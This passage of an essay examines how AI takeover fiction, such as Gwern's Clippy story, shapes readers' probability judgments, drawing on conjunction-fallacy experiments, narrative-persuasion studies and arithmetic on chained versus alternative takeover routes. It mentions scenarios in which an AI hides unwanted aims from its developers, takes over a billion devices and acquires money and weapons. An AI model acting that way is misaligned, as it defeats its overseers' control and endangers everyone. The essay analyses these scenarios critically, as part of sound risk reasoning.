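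Yudkowsky also thought a film could do harm before anyone judged whether it was likely. He compared *The Matrix* to a proposition that takes 100 bits to specify. Singling it out from all possible futures as worth considering would take about 98 bits of evidence, enough to raise its odds from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ to about 1 to 4. A few more bits would make it nearly certain. People who begin by asking whether the film will come true have skipped the step that requires nearly all the evidence. They also adopt its framing of a struggle between "us" and "them" and stop thinking about how many kinds of mind an AI might have.

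Yudkowsky had caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that Vernor Vinge didn't expect brain implants to increase intelligence much, because a character with advanced implants in one of Vinge's novels wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

Seven months after this essay, he published "That Alien Message". The story has a clear "us" and "them" and portrays the AI as a crowd of clever humans. The cryptography researcher thought "That Alien Message" had done real damage by giving people the wrong intuitions about how much faster near-term AI would be, and feared the Clippy story would do the same.

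Yudkowsky can reply that his essay forbids using invented events as evidence, not writing stories. A reader can test whether he follows this rule by removing the plot and checking which claims still have support. His claim about how little people extract from their data still has support, because he argues for it in the essay. The captives' speed is supported only by the plot, so a reader who finishes the story expecting the same speed from a real AI has learned it from fictional evidence.

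LessWrong's *Fiction* page quotes another possible defence from Yudkowsky: "Nonfiction conveys knowledge, fiction conveys experience." By this reasoning, "That Alien Message" can show what it would be like to think much faster than one's jailers, while non-fiction has to establish whether AI will do so. This resolves the tension for an author who keeps the two jobs separate, but for readers only if they do the same, and psychologists have found that they often don't.

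### What experiments found

Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable, because whenever the longer claim is true, the shorter one is true too. Judging the longer claim to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) reviews the main experiments, most of them by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

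In the best-known study, 88 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned against discrimination. They then ranked eight statements about her, and 89 per cent thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. The description sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, so adding the feminist detail makes the statement resemble Linda more even though it makes it less probable.

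Some critics suspected that the students had misunderstood the question. A betting experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983 makes that explanation harder to sustain. They told 125 students that someone would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. Each student picked one of three sequences, and would win $25 if it appeared:

- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with a green roll added at the start, so it can't appear without the first. But its share of green is closer to the die's, and 65 per cent of the students chose it. The first sequence has about a 12 per cent chance of appearing in 20 rolls and the second about 8 per cent, so choosing the second reduced the average value of the bet from about $3.10 to $2.00.

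The experiment closest to reading a takeover story involved professional forecasters. In 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities. Neither group saw the other's question, just as the reader of a story sees a detailed path to disaster without a bare statement of the outcome to compare it with.

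The second group may have learned from its question about a way relations could break down that the first group hadn't thought of, which could explain part of this result. The first group should have considered more causes, but the second wasn't necessarily being illogical. A story can inform people in the same way. A reader who had never imagined that a model might mistake itself for a character could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk after reading Gwern. This explanation doesn't apply to the die problem, because the students learn nothing new from the extra green roll.

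Detail can also distort what people are willing to pay. In another experiment Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip, which includes both flights. Yudkowsky warned that detailed reassurances mislead in the same way. A plan that needs five institutions to each do their job can sound safer than it is, even though humanity may be lost if any one of them fails.

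In *Burdensome Details* (September 2007), Yudkowsky suggested that readers notice the word "and", ask how anyone knows each detail, and add up improbabilities instead of averaging them. If one event has a probability of a half (1 bit) and another, independent event has a probability of a sixteenth (4 bits), the chance of both is a thirty-second (5 bits). LessWrong members put the advice more strongly in *[SEQ RERUN] Burdensome Details*, saying that each added detail should feel as if it drives the probability towards zero.

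The floating-point flaw shows how a storyteller can, perhaps without meaning to, exploit the feeling that added detail makes a story more likely. Gwern has edited his story since 2022 (it now includes a joke about Twitter's 2023 name change), and the current text explains the odd numbers as a deliberate disguise. This explanation makes the flaw easier to accept, but the story then needs dishonest designers as well as a flaw. Withdrawing the doubtful claim, as an essayist usually would, would have made the account more probable.

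Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without evidence. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated the result it had imagined as more likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman and his colleagues found that the effect also depends on how easy the event is to imagine. People who imagined catching a disease with familiar, concrete symptoms thought they were more likely to get it, but those who struggled to imagine a disease with vague symptoms thought they were less likely to.

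These results could count for or against takeover stories. If people underestimate the chance of a takeover because they find it hard to picture, a vivid story may move their estimate closer to the truth. If their estimate was already about right, the same story will push it too high. Readers can't use the feeling that a scenario has become more real to tell which of these has happened.

People also learn false facts from fiction. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) gave readers short stories that contained both correct and incorrect statements, then tested their general knowledge. Readers who had read an incorrect statement were more likely to give it as an answer. Marsh and Lisa Fazio later found that readers still relied on such stories after being warned that the stories contained errors.

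A label may not help much either. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story about a murder in a shopping mall, presenting it to some as fact and to others as fiction. The label made little difference, but the readers who were most absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to its message and noticed fewer false notes when asked to mark them. If this applies to the Clippy story, the readers who enjoy it most will be the worst at checking it. Gwern's plan for a second reading might then be useful for a reason he didn't give, since people who already know the ending may read more critically.

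Stories have limited power to persuade. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined dozens of experiments that compared people who had read or seen a narrative with people who had not. The correlation between exposure and a change in beliefs was 0.17, so exposure accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. Traci Freling and her colleagues (2020) compared anecdotes with statistics across 61 papers and found that statistics were generally more persuasive. Anecdotes were more persuasive when the threat was severe, concerned health or affected the audience personally. A takeover that kills everyone is severe and personal, so a story about it may persuade more than statistics, though most of the anecdotes in those studies did not involve invented technology.

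### Chains and alternative routes

Suppose that a takeover story has ten necessary steps, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if all the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole sequence happens is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent.

Now suppose that there are 20 independent routes to a takeover, each with an 11 per cent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90 per cent.

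According to Yudkowsky's review, people tend to overestimate the chance that a series of events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. Seven independent events with a 90 per cent chance each all occur 48 per cent of the time, and at least one of seven independent events with a 10 per cent chance each occurs 52 per cent of the time. A sceptic can use the first calculation to dismiss any particular story, and an alarmed reader can use the second to argue that a takeover may be likely even if each story is unlikely. Yudkowsky put human extinction in the second category and remarked that a list of alternatives makes an "unpoetic-sounding prophecy". A short story usually follows only one of the alternatives.

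The results depend heavily on the figure for each step.

| Chance of each step | All ten steps succeed | At least one of 20 independent routes succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 70% | 3% | 44% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a step in an imaginary takeover to within ten percentage points. If the takeover requires two such steps, someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance should expect it to happen, while someone who gives each 70 per cent should think it slightly less likely than not, even though they agree about nearly everything in the story.

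The assumption that the steps are independent is more doubtful. The first sum doesn't depend on it, because each 80 per cent already takes the earlier steps into account. But a reader who judges each step in isolation can be too sceptical. An AI that has just taken over a billion devices has shown that it is very capable, so its next step is more likely to succeed than it seemed at the start. If success at the first step guaranteed the rest, the whole story would have an 80 per cent chance.

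The second sum does assume that the routes are independent, but the routes in these stories have a lot in common. Although Clippy, U3 and Sable get money and weapons in different ways, each has aims that its developers don't want and fail to detect in time. If all 20 routes share one of their ten steps, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 90 to 76 per cent. It falls to 33 per cent if they share five steps, and to 11 per cent if they share all ten, because there is then only one route.

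A writer can also make it seem that there are more routes than there are by varying the details. Stealing money through a flaw in floating-point numbers and stealing it through a more ordinary flaw are two versions of the same step. The opposite mistake was made by the people who told Critch how they would prevent each disaster he described and then stopped worrying. They had worked out how to prevent one version and assumed that this took care of the whole class.

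Essays can have the same weakness as stories. In an appendix to *Existential Risks*, Bostrom lists 11 links by which competition might eliminate the activities that people value, and calls the result "something like a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". Several of the links are definitions or well-known facts, so a reader shouldn't assign them all the same probability and multiply. But Bostrom numbers the links, so a reader can find the doubtful ones. A reader of the Clippy story has to separate the necessary steps from the jokes, the scenery and the researcher's social life before calculating a probability.

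### When one case is enough

One possible case, however unlikely, refutes the claim that something is impossible, so Gwern can give HQU an extraordinary run of luck. He can also get an incidental detail wrong if a realistic substitute would serve the same purpose in the plot, as the cryptography researcher's example of a counterfeiting flaw would. Because the training method is unknown, the story might still be a fair example of how a takeover could happen, but not of how one could happen with the technology of 2022.

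nostalgebraist's question about HQU's structure is more serious for an existence proof than any single bad link. Every part of a machine can be possible on its own while the combination is not, and a story can easily hide the conflict because the author only has to say that the machine works. Engineers would discover the problem when they tried to build it. A reader who wants to use the story as a proof has to do some of that work on paper.

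Davidmanheim is right to use Gwern's story as a reply to people who think AI can't become unsafe, but claims too much for it. The story challenges the view that a small training run could never produce a dangerous system, but someone who thinks it almost certainly wouldn't can accept every step and keep the same opinion.

Another reader asked for a similarly detailed scenario with a different ending, in which a takeoff begins the following week among a great power's cyber-weapons and the AI models itself on a character devoted to maximising Russia, but still turns out friendly. If somebody wrote that story as carefully as Gwern wrote his, with as many links, both stories could show that their endings are possible. Checking every reference in both would not tell a reader how likely either ending is.
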